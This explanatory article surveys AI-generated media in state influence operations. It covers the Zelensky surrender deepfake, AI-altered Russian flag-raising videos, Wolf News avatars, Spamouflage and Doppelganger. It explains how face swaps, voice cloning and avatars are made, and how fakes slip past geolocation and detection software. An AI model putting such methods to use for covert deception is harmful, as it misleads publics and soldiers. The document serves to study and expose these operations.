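# Synthetic media in state influence operations and wartime disinformation

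## What counts as synthetic media in a state influence operation, and how is its reach graded?

Synthetic media are video, audio, images or text that artificial intelligence has generated or altered. Governments and groups aligned with them use synthetic media to deceive audiences at home, abroad and in war. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. Other well-known cases are "Wolf News", an invented broadcaster with computer-generated presenters, and Doppelganger, a Russian operation that copies the websites of Western newspapers. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), found that AI tools were used in 147 of the 540 incidents of foreign manipulation it recorded in 2025, up from 41 the year before. The service monitors only some regions and languages, so its figures are better evidence that AI use is growing than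 of how widespread it is.

A deepfake is a type of synthetic media, a video or audio clip in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. The Zelensky video was a deepfake. A synthetic newsreader who impersonates no real person is not a deepfake. Old footage with a false caption is neither a deepfake nor synthetic media, although it may deceive just as many people.

### How the main products are made

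A generated face begins as random numbers. In the older method, a generative adversarial network, one neural network turns the numbers into a picture while another is trained to distinguish its pictures from real photographs, and this competition improves both. Newer diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, so they can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits a written prompt. Operators use the results as profile pictures for people who do not exist. Because these pictures have no original, investigators cannot trace them to a source with a reverse image search, as they often can with stolen photographs.

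The classic face swap uses one encoder and two decoders. The encoder reduces any face to a compact description of its expression, angle and lighting, and each decoder is trained to rebuild one person's face from that description. When the target's decoder rebuilds encoded frames of an actor, the target appears to make the actor's expressions. Lip-sync keeps the real footage of the target and redraws only the mouth and jaw to match a new soundtrack.

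That soundtrack may come from a cloned voice. A speech model trained on many speakers turns a recording of the target, sometimes only seconds long, into a numerical description of the voice, and can then read any text aloud in that voice. Other systems convert a performer's speech into the target's voice, keeping the performer's timing and emphasis. The EEAS reports that in 2025 operators moved from generic AI voice-overs to cloning.

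A company makes an AI avatar by filming a hired actor and training a model on the footage, then offers the avatar to customers as a presenter. The customer types a script and picks a language, and the software generates the speech and animates the face to match. The same avatar can present a bank's training course or a news bulletin from a fictitious broadcaster.

Text-to-video extends diffusion from a single picture to a sequence of frames, and the model removes noise from them together so that people and objects keep their shape from one frame to the next. It needs only a description or a still picture to animate, not footage of the event. AI-altered footage starts from a real recording. The operator marks an area or describes a change, and the model fills it in to match the surrounding light and texture. The same technique works on stills. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows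 an original picture of a data centre beside an AI-edited version that a probably inauthentic account posted on X. These alterations are difficult for fact-checkers because the buildings and landscape that a viewer might check are genuine.

### When a clip becomes part of an operation

None of these techniques is deceptive in itself. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation by its covert or deceptive methods, regardless of who runs it or whether its message is true, so a campaign that uses fake accounts to spread accurate news still qualifies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also defines such operations by concealment, either of the operators' identity or of their intentions. In practice, the term covers coordinated, deceptive attempts to shape opinion or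 decisions that hide either who is behind them or what is true. Besides persuading people, Goldstein and colleagues write, an operation may aim to activate those who already agree or to distract an audience, which works if it keeps them from thinking about something else.

Open state propaganda falls outside the definition as long as the state identifies itself as the source and does not fabricate. A Russian state channel that praises the war under its own logo may be misleading, but viewers know whose channel it is. If the same text reappears on a site posing as a local newspaper, the operation is covert. The EEAS describes material from CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, being laundered this way. Some cases fall in between, such as a government posting a deepfake from its own verified account. The government doesn't hide its identity, but it deceives people about what happened.

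*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) offers a framework that helps to sort such cases by separating the manipulative actor, the deceptive behaviour and the harmful content. Camille François, then a researcher at the network-analysis company Graphika, observed that American public debate had focused on actors, while technology companies had focused on behaviour and governments on content, the only one of the three that an ordinary user can see.

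In an invented example, a film student generates a twenty-second clip of a supermarket with bare shelves and posts it under her own name as a scene from her next short film. A week before an election, a contractor for a foreign intelligence service downloads the file. Sixty accounts with AI-generated profile photos post it as footage from "our town this morning", then reply to one another in alarm. Software that detects AI-generated video would give the same result for both uses, because they differ only in who posts the clip, how they post it and what they claim it shows.

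Platforms often act on behaviour for this reason. In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines. It said it was acting on fake accounts and coordination, not on the posts themselves, although François notes that later analysis found hate speech and doctored pictures of politicians among the posts. AI has not replaced the other tools used in these operations either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes operators who typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

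### Who is behind it

Attribution is the judgement of who runs an operation. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adapts a scheme by the researchers James Pamment and Victoria Smith that sorts the evidence into three kinds:

- **Technical evidence** is the trail of infrastructure and money, such as domain registrations, server addresses and payments.
- **Behavioural evidence** concerns how accounts act: when they post, what they copy and whom they amplify.
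- **Contextual evidence** comes from the message and its setting, including the language, the political moment and who stands to gain.

Some of this information is public. Companies hold some of it, such as login records or, in OpenAI's case, what users type. In one operation that OpenAI described in June 2026, the operators used ChatGPT to polish their own work reports. Intelligence services hold other information, which Microsoft leaves out of its model.

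Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, show how different kinds of evidence combine. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, looked for replacement sites. They counted a site as RT's only if it matched at least two technical markers, such as a name server that RT already used and a shared Google Analytics tracking number. Those matches are strong evidence, but the technical evidence is weaker for fondfbr.ru, the site where a false story about deported Ukrainian children began. It consists of a Russian registrar, an owner listed as a private person, and a server shared with about 1,700 other sites. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that any of these could be innocent, so the finding relies on the site's public association with Yevgeny Prigozhin,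 who founded Russia's best-known troll farm.

Contextual evidence is the easiest kind to gather but also the easiest to misread, because several governments may want the same outcome. Microsoft also warns of "false flag" efforts, in which one country disguises its campaign as another's. Analysts therefore state how confident they are in their attributions. Microsoft's high-confidence judgments generally rest on high-quality information but can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but too thin or poorly corroborated to justify high confidence. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or its source is doubtful.

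An analyst's confidence in an attribution is separate from how specific the attribution is. An attribution may name only the country from which the operators worked, or it may also name an organisation, a government contract or the individual operators. Three labels are common, though publishers do not use them uniformly. In a *state-run* operation, a government directs the work through its own staff or hired proxies. In a *state-linked* operation, evidence such as money, shared infrastructure or personal ties connects the operators to a government without proving that it gave the orders. *State-aligned* operators promote a government's positions, and their activity may match that of its known outlets, but nobody has demonstrated a tie.

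Of the roughly 3,000 most active channels that the EEAS mapped for 2025, 86% were state-aligned, the weakest label. Another 7% were state-controlled outlets, 4.5% were state-linked and 2.5% were official state channels. The EEAS attributed 29% of incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed but noted signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese infrastructure. Much of what commentators call Russian or Chinese disinformation is therefore identified by coordination and resemblance.

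Russia, China and Iran deny the accusations. After OpenAI described a large covert campaign by Chinese law enforcement in February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) carried a reply that claimed no knowledge of the matter and said the accusation had no basis. Such denials are little help in judging the accusations, because a government would issue them whether or not it was guilty. But outsiders often cannot check the accusations either, because the decisive records are on a company's servers.

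### The Breakout Scale

Identifying who made a piece of content does not show whether it had any impact. *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 Brookings Institution paper by Ben Nimmo, proposes a way to grade operations while they are still running, using evidence any investigator can observe. The scale has six categories, based mainly on how many platforms carry the content and how many communities it reaches. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. The examples below come from Nimmo's 2022 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, and none depends on AI.

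| Category | Where the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that only retweet one another |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or one platform but several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that planted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly unnoticed |
| Three | Several platforms and several communities | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media reported on it |
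| Four | Mainstream media, beyond social media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian trolls |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates and other high-profile people | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syria's White Helmets |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action, or a call for violence | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by the Indian Chronicles network |

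Operators can reach Category Three largely by their own efforts, by opening accounts on other platforms and finding new groups to post in. They need someone else's audience to reach Four or Five. A newspaper can raise an operation to Four by repeating its claim uncritically, even without endorsing it. Nimmo ranks celebrities higher because a political candidate prompts coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star reaches people who may not follow the news. Operations can also skip categories. Secondary Infektion jumped from Two to Five in 2019, when the British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presented trade documents that it had leaked online. Nimmo therefore advises grading a long campaign moment by moment.

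The top category, Six, is less consistently defined than the rest. In the 2020 wording, an operation qualifies if it includes a call for violence, apparently however few people saw it. Under the 2022 essay, it must have a direct effect in the real world, or in law, policy or diplomacy, or pose a credible risk of one. Generic threats from people with no evident means of carrying them out don't count. An obscure post urging a riot could therefore be rated Six under the 2020 wording and One under the 2022 essay.

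The scale measures spread, which Nimmo treats as *potential* impact. An operation fails if nobody sees it, but wide reach alone does not make it a success. The scale does not measure belief or behaviour, and Goldstein and colleagues call likes, clicks and shares inadequate proxies for influence. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter test by requiring a change in behaviour, measured against an estimate of what would have happened without the operation. Few studies come close to meeting this test. One study cited by Goldstein and colleagues compared Twitter users who had interacted with Russian troll accounts in late 2017 with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on their political attitudes.

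A low grade can also mislead, because the scale suits operations that seek a mass audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) points to a type that does not. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported on a firm that ran AI-assisted personas for paying clients and focused on building relationships inside communities. A persona of this kind might win the trust of forty well-placed people and still be graded Category One.

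### The forecast of January 2023

Goldstein and colleagues came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. They published their paper in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. It is the most useful baseline for judging later developments because they predicted specific changes and organized them by François's framework.

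On actors, they predicted that cheaper text would draw more, and more varied, propagandists into the field and favour firms that sell propaganda as a service. On behaviour, they expected automation to let campaigns grow, make expensive methods such as testing messages across platforms affordable, and allow new ones, such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time. On content, they expected messages to become more persuasive, especially where the operators knew little of the target's language or culture. They also expected campaigns to become harder to discover. Investigators had often caught them through text copied between accounts or small errors such as misused idioms, which a language model can avoid by wording each post differently and fluently.

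They were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists, but much less sure how. They presented the specific changes as possibilities, and disclosed that several of the group worked for AI developers. They limited themselves to text, which they considered less studied than video and harder to recognise as machine-made, so using evidence about deepfakes to test their forecast means extending it beyond what they claimed. Even if the forecast about production is correct, propagandists must still get the material in front of people and affect what those people believe, two obstacles that the paper lists.

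The predictions also differ in how easy they are to test. If scale is growing, investigators should find more posts and sites. Testing a claim about persuasion requires a comparison group. The prediction about discovery is the hardest to test, because the public record includes only campaigns that someone discovered.

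## How has fabricated video been used in war?

### The surrender video of March 2022

The first deepfake to spread widely in the war in Ukraine came after two weeks of official warnings. On 2 March 2022, a week into Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government warned the public that Russia might fake a surrender by President Zelensky, according to The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering*. Ukraine's military intelligence agency also released a video that month about how such fakes could cause panic. Warning people about a likely falsehood before it appears is called prebunking.

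On 16 March, hackers put the fake video on the website of Segodnya, a Russian-language Ukrainian tabloid, and broke into the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. They used the ticker to urge Ukrainians to give up their weapons and to claim falsely that Zelensky had fled Kyiv. The Quint reports that the video also aired live. But the channel mentioned only the ticker and the website in its statement, which Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* reproduces, so television viewers probably saw the ticker message but not the video.

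The video ran for about a minute. According to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), the lip-sync was passable, but viewers quickly noticed that the accent was wrong. The head did not fit the body, which hardly moved. Zelensky responded the same day with his own video on Telegram and Instagram. He called the fake a childish provocation and said he would ask only Russian soldiers to lay down their arms.

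Meta removed the deepfake under its policy against misleading manipulated media and alerted other platforms, according to a statement by its head of security policy quoted in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022). YouTube and Twitter also removed it, although Twitter allowed copies that exposed it as a fake. Users kept spreading it on Telegram and the Russian social network VKontakte.

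Nobody has publicly identified who made the deepfake. Both hacked outlets blamed "enemy hackers". *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics unit, DFRLab, attributed the hack to "pro-Russian actors", which describes their allegiance but not who gave the orders. The hackers may not have made the video themselves. Hetzner and Kahn point out that breaking into a broadcaster and producing a good deepfake take different skills, which would explain why a competent hack delivered such a clumsy video.

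### Why it failed

John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, gave two reasons: the deepfake was unconvincing, and Zelensky could reply fast. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness thought the government's warnings had also helped slow the video's spread in the West. All three factors were present, so this case alone can't show how much each mattered, but other fakes from the same war allow a rough comparison.

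The technology could probably have produced a better video of Zelensky. The Decoder judged at the time that a few more hours of work would have made the fake much better. Within days, the Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko shared a deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing a surrender, admitted that it was fake and boasted that it was better made than the Zelensky video. Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender* explains that its maker took genuine Kremlin footage and changed only the mouth.

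Later fakes were better made but not much more successful. In November 2023, pro-Kremlin sources released three deepfakes of General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, in which he seemed to blame Zelensky for the death of an aide. DFRLab judged them clearly better than the surrender video, despite awkward gestures and expressions. It concluded, on evidence up to April 2024, that no AI-manipulated video of the war had fooled a broad audience.

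A deception aimed at a much smaller audience was more successful. Impostors used doctored footage of Ukraine's former president, Petro Poroshenko, to hold a Zoom call with members of the International Legion, a unit of foreign volunteers. They got the volunteers to agree with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky and blamed flaws in the picture on a poor connection. No outsider can correct a fake during a private call, whereas anyone who saw the surrender video could find Zelensky's answer within hours.

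The comparison suggests that a quick, credible denial mattered at least as much as the bad editing, and that the warnings made the denial easier to believe. It also suggests that a similar fake would be more dangerous if its target were cut off, in hiding or dead. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels conceded that the video was fake but boasted that it had still led some Ukrainian troops to surrender. DFRLab reports the boast but offers no evidence that it was true.

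### Lesser-known and invented speakers

Later deepfakes used less prominent people to deliver the surrender message. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that the clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). That figure does not show how many viewers were Ukrainian or how many believed the clips.

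Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, examined an earlier deepfake of the official Rostyslav Shurma that also promoted peace on Russia's terms. His expressions did not match his voice, and Russian phrases slipped into his Ukrainian. Most viewers know a lawmaker's or an official's voice less well than the president's, so such errors may be harder to notice, and a denial from a lesser-known person will reach fewer people.

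When the speaker in a video is invented, no real person can come forward to deny the statement. On 7 May 2026, a Facebook page called Soldatska Pravda ("Soldier's Truth") posted a video of an AI-generated Ukrainian soldier who said he had not been home for two years and asked whether his sacrifice was necessary. The video drew more than 915,000 views, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), about seven times the total for the two lawmakers. In November 2025, the news agency AFP had documented AI-generated surrender videos around the embattled city of Pokrovsk.

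### Israel and Iran, June 2025

Fabricated video can also show events. During the twelve days of fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users shared AI-generated clips of missile damage in Israeli cities and of downed Israeli jets. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, reported that the three most viewed fake videos it found together had more than 100 million views. That is far more than was recorded for the Ukrainian deepfakes, but view counts don't measure state activity, since some of the accounts had no obvious tie to Tehran and some people post war footage simply to gain followers.

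In October 2025, Citizen Lab described a covert network of more than 50 inauthentic X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. It named the network PRISONBREAK. The accounts were created in 2023 but posted almost entirely from January 2025 onwards, and some of their activity was synchronized with Israel's military campaign. Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025, and at about the same time one account posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison gate. Some news outlets ran the video as genuine before experts identified it as fabricated. Citizen Lab considered the timing a strong sign that the operators had prepared in advance.

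After reviewing the alternatives, Citizen Lab judged that the explanation most consistent with the evidence was that an unidentified Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, ran the network. Organic engagement appeared limited, though some posts reached tens of thousands of views after the operators shared them in large X communities and possibly paid to promote them. The prison video spread further because journalists picked it up. Citizen Lab did not show that the network led any Iranian to revolt.

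### The flag-raising videos of 2026

People who know a place can often see that a generated war scene set there is wrong. In 2026, Russian sources avoided this problem by starting with real footage of Ukrainian villages.

The method grew out of an older one that used no AI. In 2025, small groups of Russian soldiers began slipping through gaps in the Ukrainian lines to raise a flag in front of a drone camera. Russian commanders then presented the footage as proof that they held the settlement. The soldiers often died soon afterwards, according to *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War*, published by the Ukrainian state-run outlet UNITED24 Media. With AI, a unit can add a soldier to the footage without risking anyone's life.

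The fullest account is *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the front line daily. Between 1 June and 30 August, ISW observed at least 35 videos that it suspected had been altered with AI: eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of them with high confidence. The videos featured at least 10 Russian regiments and brigades, though not every unit necessarily made one.

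Later news reports often dropped the word "suspected". The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* investigation of 9 November, describes all 35 videos as deepfakes. For the 25 or so that the software did not flag with high confidence, the evidence is mainly what trained analysts could see.

On 27 July, the Russian military blogger Divgen posted drone footage of a soldier with a flag at Bilyi Kolodyaz, a settlement in the Kharkiv region, and announced its capture. Volunteers at GeoConfirmed, a project that verifies war footage, concluded that someone had added the soldier to film from a reconnaissance drone. The soldier vanishes from the frame for no visible reason, and then the flag does too. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* reports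 that another researcher compared the scene with a satellite image and calculated that the man was three metres wide. A week later, Russia's Defence Ministry declared the settlement liberated. The Ukrainian General Staff said the nearest Russian forces were 10 kilometres away.

### Why checking the location does not help

Analysts usually verify war footage by geolocation, matching roofs, roads and treelines in a video to satellite images to find where the camera was pointing. If a soldier in the video raises a flag, they can then mark his position on a map. This works only if the soldier and the street were filmed together.

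The fabricated flag-raising videos show real streets, so geolocation matches the claimed location. GeoConfirmed placed the Bilyi Kolodyaz clip exactly where Divgen said it was. ISW thinks Russian sources probably film frontline settlements specifically to supply AI models with reference material. Several bloggers published maps or reference points with their clips, which encouraged analysts to check the location and find that it matched.

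The remaining clues are errors in the figures, and ISW lists inconsistent shadows, misproportioned soldiers and a flag that melts into a roof. Editors hide such errors by panning and zooming so that the soldier is visible only briefly, or by cutting from a close-up of a man with a flag to a wide view of the village. They also mix altered and authentic scenes in one montage, so an analyst has to judge each scene separately.

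Detection software is less useful than its confidence scores suggest. ISW found that the commercial tools sometimes miss alterations that a trained observer can plainly see, and that suspected videos increasingly pass the tools' checks. A video that passes may therefore still be altered. The figures of 10 and 35 don't give a success rate either, because nobody knows how many of the 35 were altered, or how many other fakes both the software and the analysts missed.

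The same software linked the altered footage to two publicly available video models: Sora, made by OpenAI, and Seedance, made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. OpenAI had closed Sora's app and website on 26 April 2026, before the first video in ISW's count, so anyone who used Sora that summer would have needed its programming interface. OpenAI reportedly planned to shut that down on 24 September, and ISW expected the people making the videos to move to Seedance or other models.

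### When the videos began

ISW has given conflicting dates for when AI flag videos appeared. In its September report, ISW says it first observed AI-altered flag videos on 11 June. But an ISW assessment of 11 May, quoted in Khomenko's *Russia Turns to AI-Made “Victory Videos” as Battlefield Gains in Ukraine Stall*, had already described a rise in AI-generated flag-raisings before Russia's Victory Day on 9 May. One video from that period claimed to show Ukrainian soldiers surrendering and raising a Russian flag in the village of Pyskunivka.

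Different definitions may explain part of the difference. The September report focuses on soldiers inserted into real footage, whereas Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation judged that AI had generated the address by the supposed prisoners in Pyskunivka. The report does not explain the conflict. The safest reading is that the first examples appeared by early May and became numerous in June, when ISW started counting. GeoConfirmed claimed to have found the "first case" in late July, which is certainly too late.

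### Two audiences

ISW suggests that the makers had two audiences in mind: the public, in Russia and abroad, and the units' own superiors.

The public campaign followed political events. On 3 July, Putin held a staged meeting with commanders at which he greatly exaggerated Russian gains in the city of Kostyantynivka. That day and the next, Russian sources posted at least four videos of soldiers waving flags there that were suspected of being fabricated or flagged as such by software. On 4 July, Putin also stressed the city's capture in a call with President Trump, according to his aide Yuri Ushakov. The clips supported a claim Putin was making to Washington, although there is no evidence that Trump saw or believed them.

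In mid-August, after Ukraine announced that it had liberated 26 settlements, the blogger Voin DV published flag footage from more than two dozen places and called it a response. ISW (2026), in its daily assessment of 15 August, found that some of this material was probably AI-made or AI-altered and some was old footage presented as new. It also judged that a video from the village of Oskil was probably AI-altered, and it had seen no evidence of Russian troops within 17 kilometres of the village.

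The evidence that fabricated videos were also meant to deceive commanders' superiors comes largely from Russians. On 23 July, a pro-war Telegram channel wrote that a commander had long hidden his losses by sending flag videos to the Defence Ministry, until someone noticed a soldier whose legs did not touch the ground. A week later, a source that covers Russia's northern forces reported that their commander had dismissed the head of the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment, the unit that Divgen had credited with taking Bilyi Kolodyaz. One of the regiment's battalion commanders reportedly lost his post too. In December, the military analyst Rob Lee reported that another regimental commander, near the town of Dobropillya, had been removed over AI-altered footage. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026), ISW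 could not tell whether this was an isolated case or part of an effort to stop false reporting. Superiors may have removed these officers for the deception itself or only because its exposure was embarrassing.

The best-known clip was an earlier one about Dobropillya. In October, commanders told Putin they had captured the town, and the Defence Ministry circulated footage of a soldier waving a flag from the window of a ruined building. Ruslan Leviev, who heads the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, told the *Financial Times* that the flag suddenly jumps, as if someone had attached it to the pole by its opposite edge. He said neither compression nor a camera fault could explain this. Nearly three weeks after Putin announced the capture, Ukrainian troops still held positions in the town. The clip's origin remains unknown, according to h.ua's *Російські військові використовували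 дипфейки для тверджень про захоплення Добропілля та Білого Колодязя* (2026).

A source told the *Financial Times* that a false report of a capture passes from colonel to general to the General Staff and finally to Putin. Staff officers then write new orders, the source said, for troops who are not where the reports place them. If that is right, Russian soldiers may be the people these videos harm most directly.

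### Individual units or a central programme?

In May, ISW took the growing complexity of the videos and their use of AI as signs of a coordinated Kremlin campaign. By September, it considered the altered footage a "grassroots effort" by several bloggers and a subset of units, not a centralized or standard practice. The later view is more convincing because one blogger can produce an elaborate montage with cheap public tools, which makes complexity weak evidence of central control. A central programme would also have little reason to dismiss its own contributors.

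"Grassroots" videos can still be tied to the state. A regiment is a state body even when nobody in Moscow has ordered its videos, and the Defence Ministry reposted several clips despite obvious flaws. Most likely, units and friendly bloggers make the footage under pressure to show results, and the ministry spreads whatever suits its story. ISW can call the result part of a deliberate Kremlin campaign without claiming that the Kremlin commissions the fakes.

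The videos have not fooled the people mapping the war. Putin claimed gains of 1,301 square kilometres for September 2026. Slivochny Kapriz, an openly pro-Russian mapping project, found that Russian-held territory grew by 177 square kilometres, UNITED24 Media reports. ISW calculated that Russia took 176 square kilometres and lost 256. Russian pro-war bloggers have also mocked the fakes. ISW's data do not show whether the videos fooled ordinary Russian viewers, because it counted videos and units but did not measure audiences or beliefs.

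Sources in Ukraine's military command told BBC News Ukraine in September that real infiltration remains the main tactic, and that units turn to AI when they cannot get even a small group into a village. The fakes are also covering more subjects. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a 15 November clip, cited by ISW as AI-doctored, that purportedly showed a Russian artillery strike in the town of Druzhkivka. ISW also expects fabricated satellite images, which would be a harder problem because analysts used satellite images to measure the three-metre-wide soldier.

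## How do covert state networks use generated presenters, voices and news outlets?

Covert networks more often invent a messenger, such as a newsreader, a local newspaper or a witness to a crime, than invent an event, as in the flag-raising videos. AI can now supply any of these messengers cheaply, and the networks differ more in how they find an audience than in the AI they use.

### Wolf News

In late 2022, Graphika analysts were tracking Spamouflage, a pro-China influence operation that floods social media with propaganda, when they noticed its accounts promoting two unusual videos on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, reported that the videos had much in common with the operation's earlier ones. They ran for one and a half to three minutes and used stock pictures, borrowed news footage and a robotic English voice-over.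 Unlike the earlier videos, they had a male and a female newsreader, who appeared under the logo of "Wolf News", a broadcaster that probably never existed. One video accused the US government of hypocrisy over gun violence, and the other called for China and the United States to cooperate on the global economic recovery.

Graphika first assumed that the newsreaders were paid actors, because an unconnected operation in Pakistan had hired people to read its scripts. A reverse image search then turned up the same two faces in marketing videos in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the man said, "Hello, my name is Mr. Cruise. And I'm an avatar." Both faces were in the online catalogue of Synthesia, a British company that sells AI avatars, under the names "Jason" and "Anna". The image search worked because many customers were using the same avatars.

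Synthesia's subscriptions started at $30 a month, and its software could make a video in minutes. The company said it screened all content before release and did not tolerate political material. The Wolf News videos still got through the screening, though a script about economic cooperation may have read much like one for an ordinary corporate video.

Graphika found a state-aligned operation using video of AI-generated people, which it had never seen before. None of the videos passed 300 views. Their scripts were full of grammatical errors, and the operation relied on fake accounts to share the videos. Graphika judged that the main benefits to the operators were speed and low cost. Within weeks, unidentified people had used the same tools to make videos aimed at Burkina Faso.

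### Spamouflage and the "cyber special operations"

Spamouflage kept experimenting, and was active on more than 40 platforms when Graphika's *The Americans* described its attempts to pose as US voters. *Cheap Tricks*, a later Graphika study (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), gives the example of an X account called @Harlan_RNC. Before the 2024 US election, the operators used the same AI avatar as the account's face and as the narrator of videos on divisive American topics. The presenters' lips and bodies were still out of sync, and the scripts still contained mistakes.

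In August 2023, Meta attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT account that it had banned and linked to one such person. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one report, a single province had 300 operators, and according to others, there were equivalent teams elsewhere. The operators ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and claimed to work across more than 300 foreign platforms.

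In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister, who had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The draft plan involved posting negative comments about her, sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, accusing her of far-right sympathies, and stoking anger over the cost of living and US tariffs. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

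OpenAI's investigators then searched for a hashtag from the report, which translates as "right-wing symbiont". They found it on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, next to memes of Takaichi. One Pixiv account had posted five cartoons and labelled four as AI-generated. In November, the same memes appeared with a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, apparently because someone had corrected the language. The most viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no version of the YouTube video had more than four. The user conceded in the report that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

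ChatGPT refused the request, but the campaign had other tools. The reports claimed that provincial teams had tried the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so their makers cannot see or block what a user does with them. OpenAI learned of the plan only because the user also asked ChatGPT for help with it.

The claims about scale need some caution, since officials writing to their superiors have reasons to inflate them. OpenAI could not verify all of them, but several matched public traces. For example, the officials described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents. The same phrase is the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024. The officials also reported that of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms,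 fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) drew over 300 shares or comments. This figure is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

Engagement is a poor measure of harassment, however, because the intended audience may be one person. The operators claimed to have faked an obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and such material did circulate in August 2023. They also claimed to have provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm why.

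### Shadow Play

In 2023 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, exposed another pro-China network, Shadow Play. The network had at least 30 YouTube channels and had produced more than 4,500 video essays, mostly about China's supposed lead over the United States in technology and trade. In each video, an AI voice read a script over stock footage and clips from text-to-video software. The thumbnails were also AI-generated. The network's view counts were large but are hard to interpret.

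The channels collected 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views, an average of about 27,000 per video. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that some videos had no comments, and that the comments on others probably came from inauthentic accounts. The missing comments make the view count poor evidence of an interested audience, although they do not prove that the viewers were fake, since people often watch videos without commenting.

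### Doppelganger

Doppelganger relies on the reputations of real newspapers. Its method has four steps:

1. The operators register a web address close to that of a real outlet, such as the *Washington Post* or Fox News.
2. They copy the outlet's logo and layout to build a spoofed site.
3. They publish a pro-Russian article there in the style of the outlet.
4. They spread the link through fake social media accounts and paid advertisements, so that a reader who clicks seems to land on a trusted newspaper.

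In France, the campaign put at least 58 articles on copies of *20 Minutes*, *Le Monde*, *Le Parisien* and *Le Figaro*, according to VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a spoofed report, based on a real *Guardian* story, that accused Ukraine of staging the killings of civilians in Bucha.

Meta and the US Treasury linked the operation to the Russian government and two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura National Technologies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue later connected it to Argon Labs, a Moscow marketing company. A 2024 US Justice Department affidavit documented spoofed American sites.

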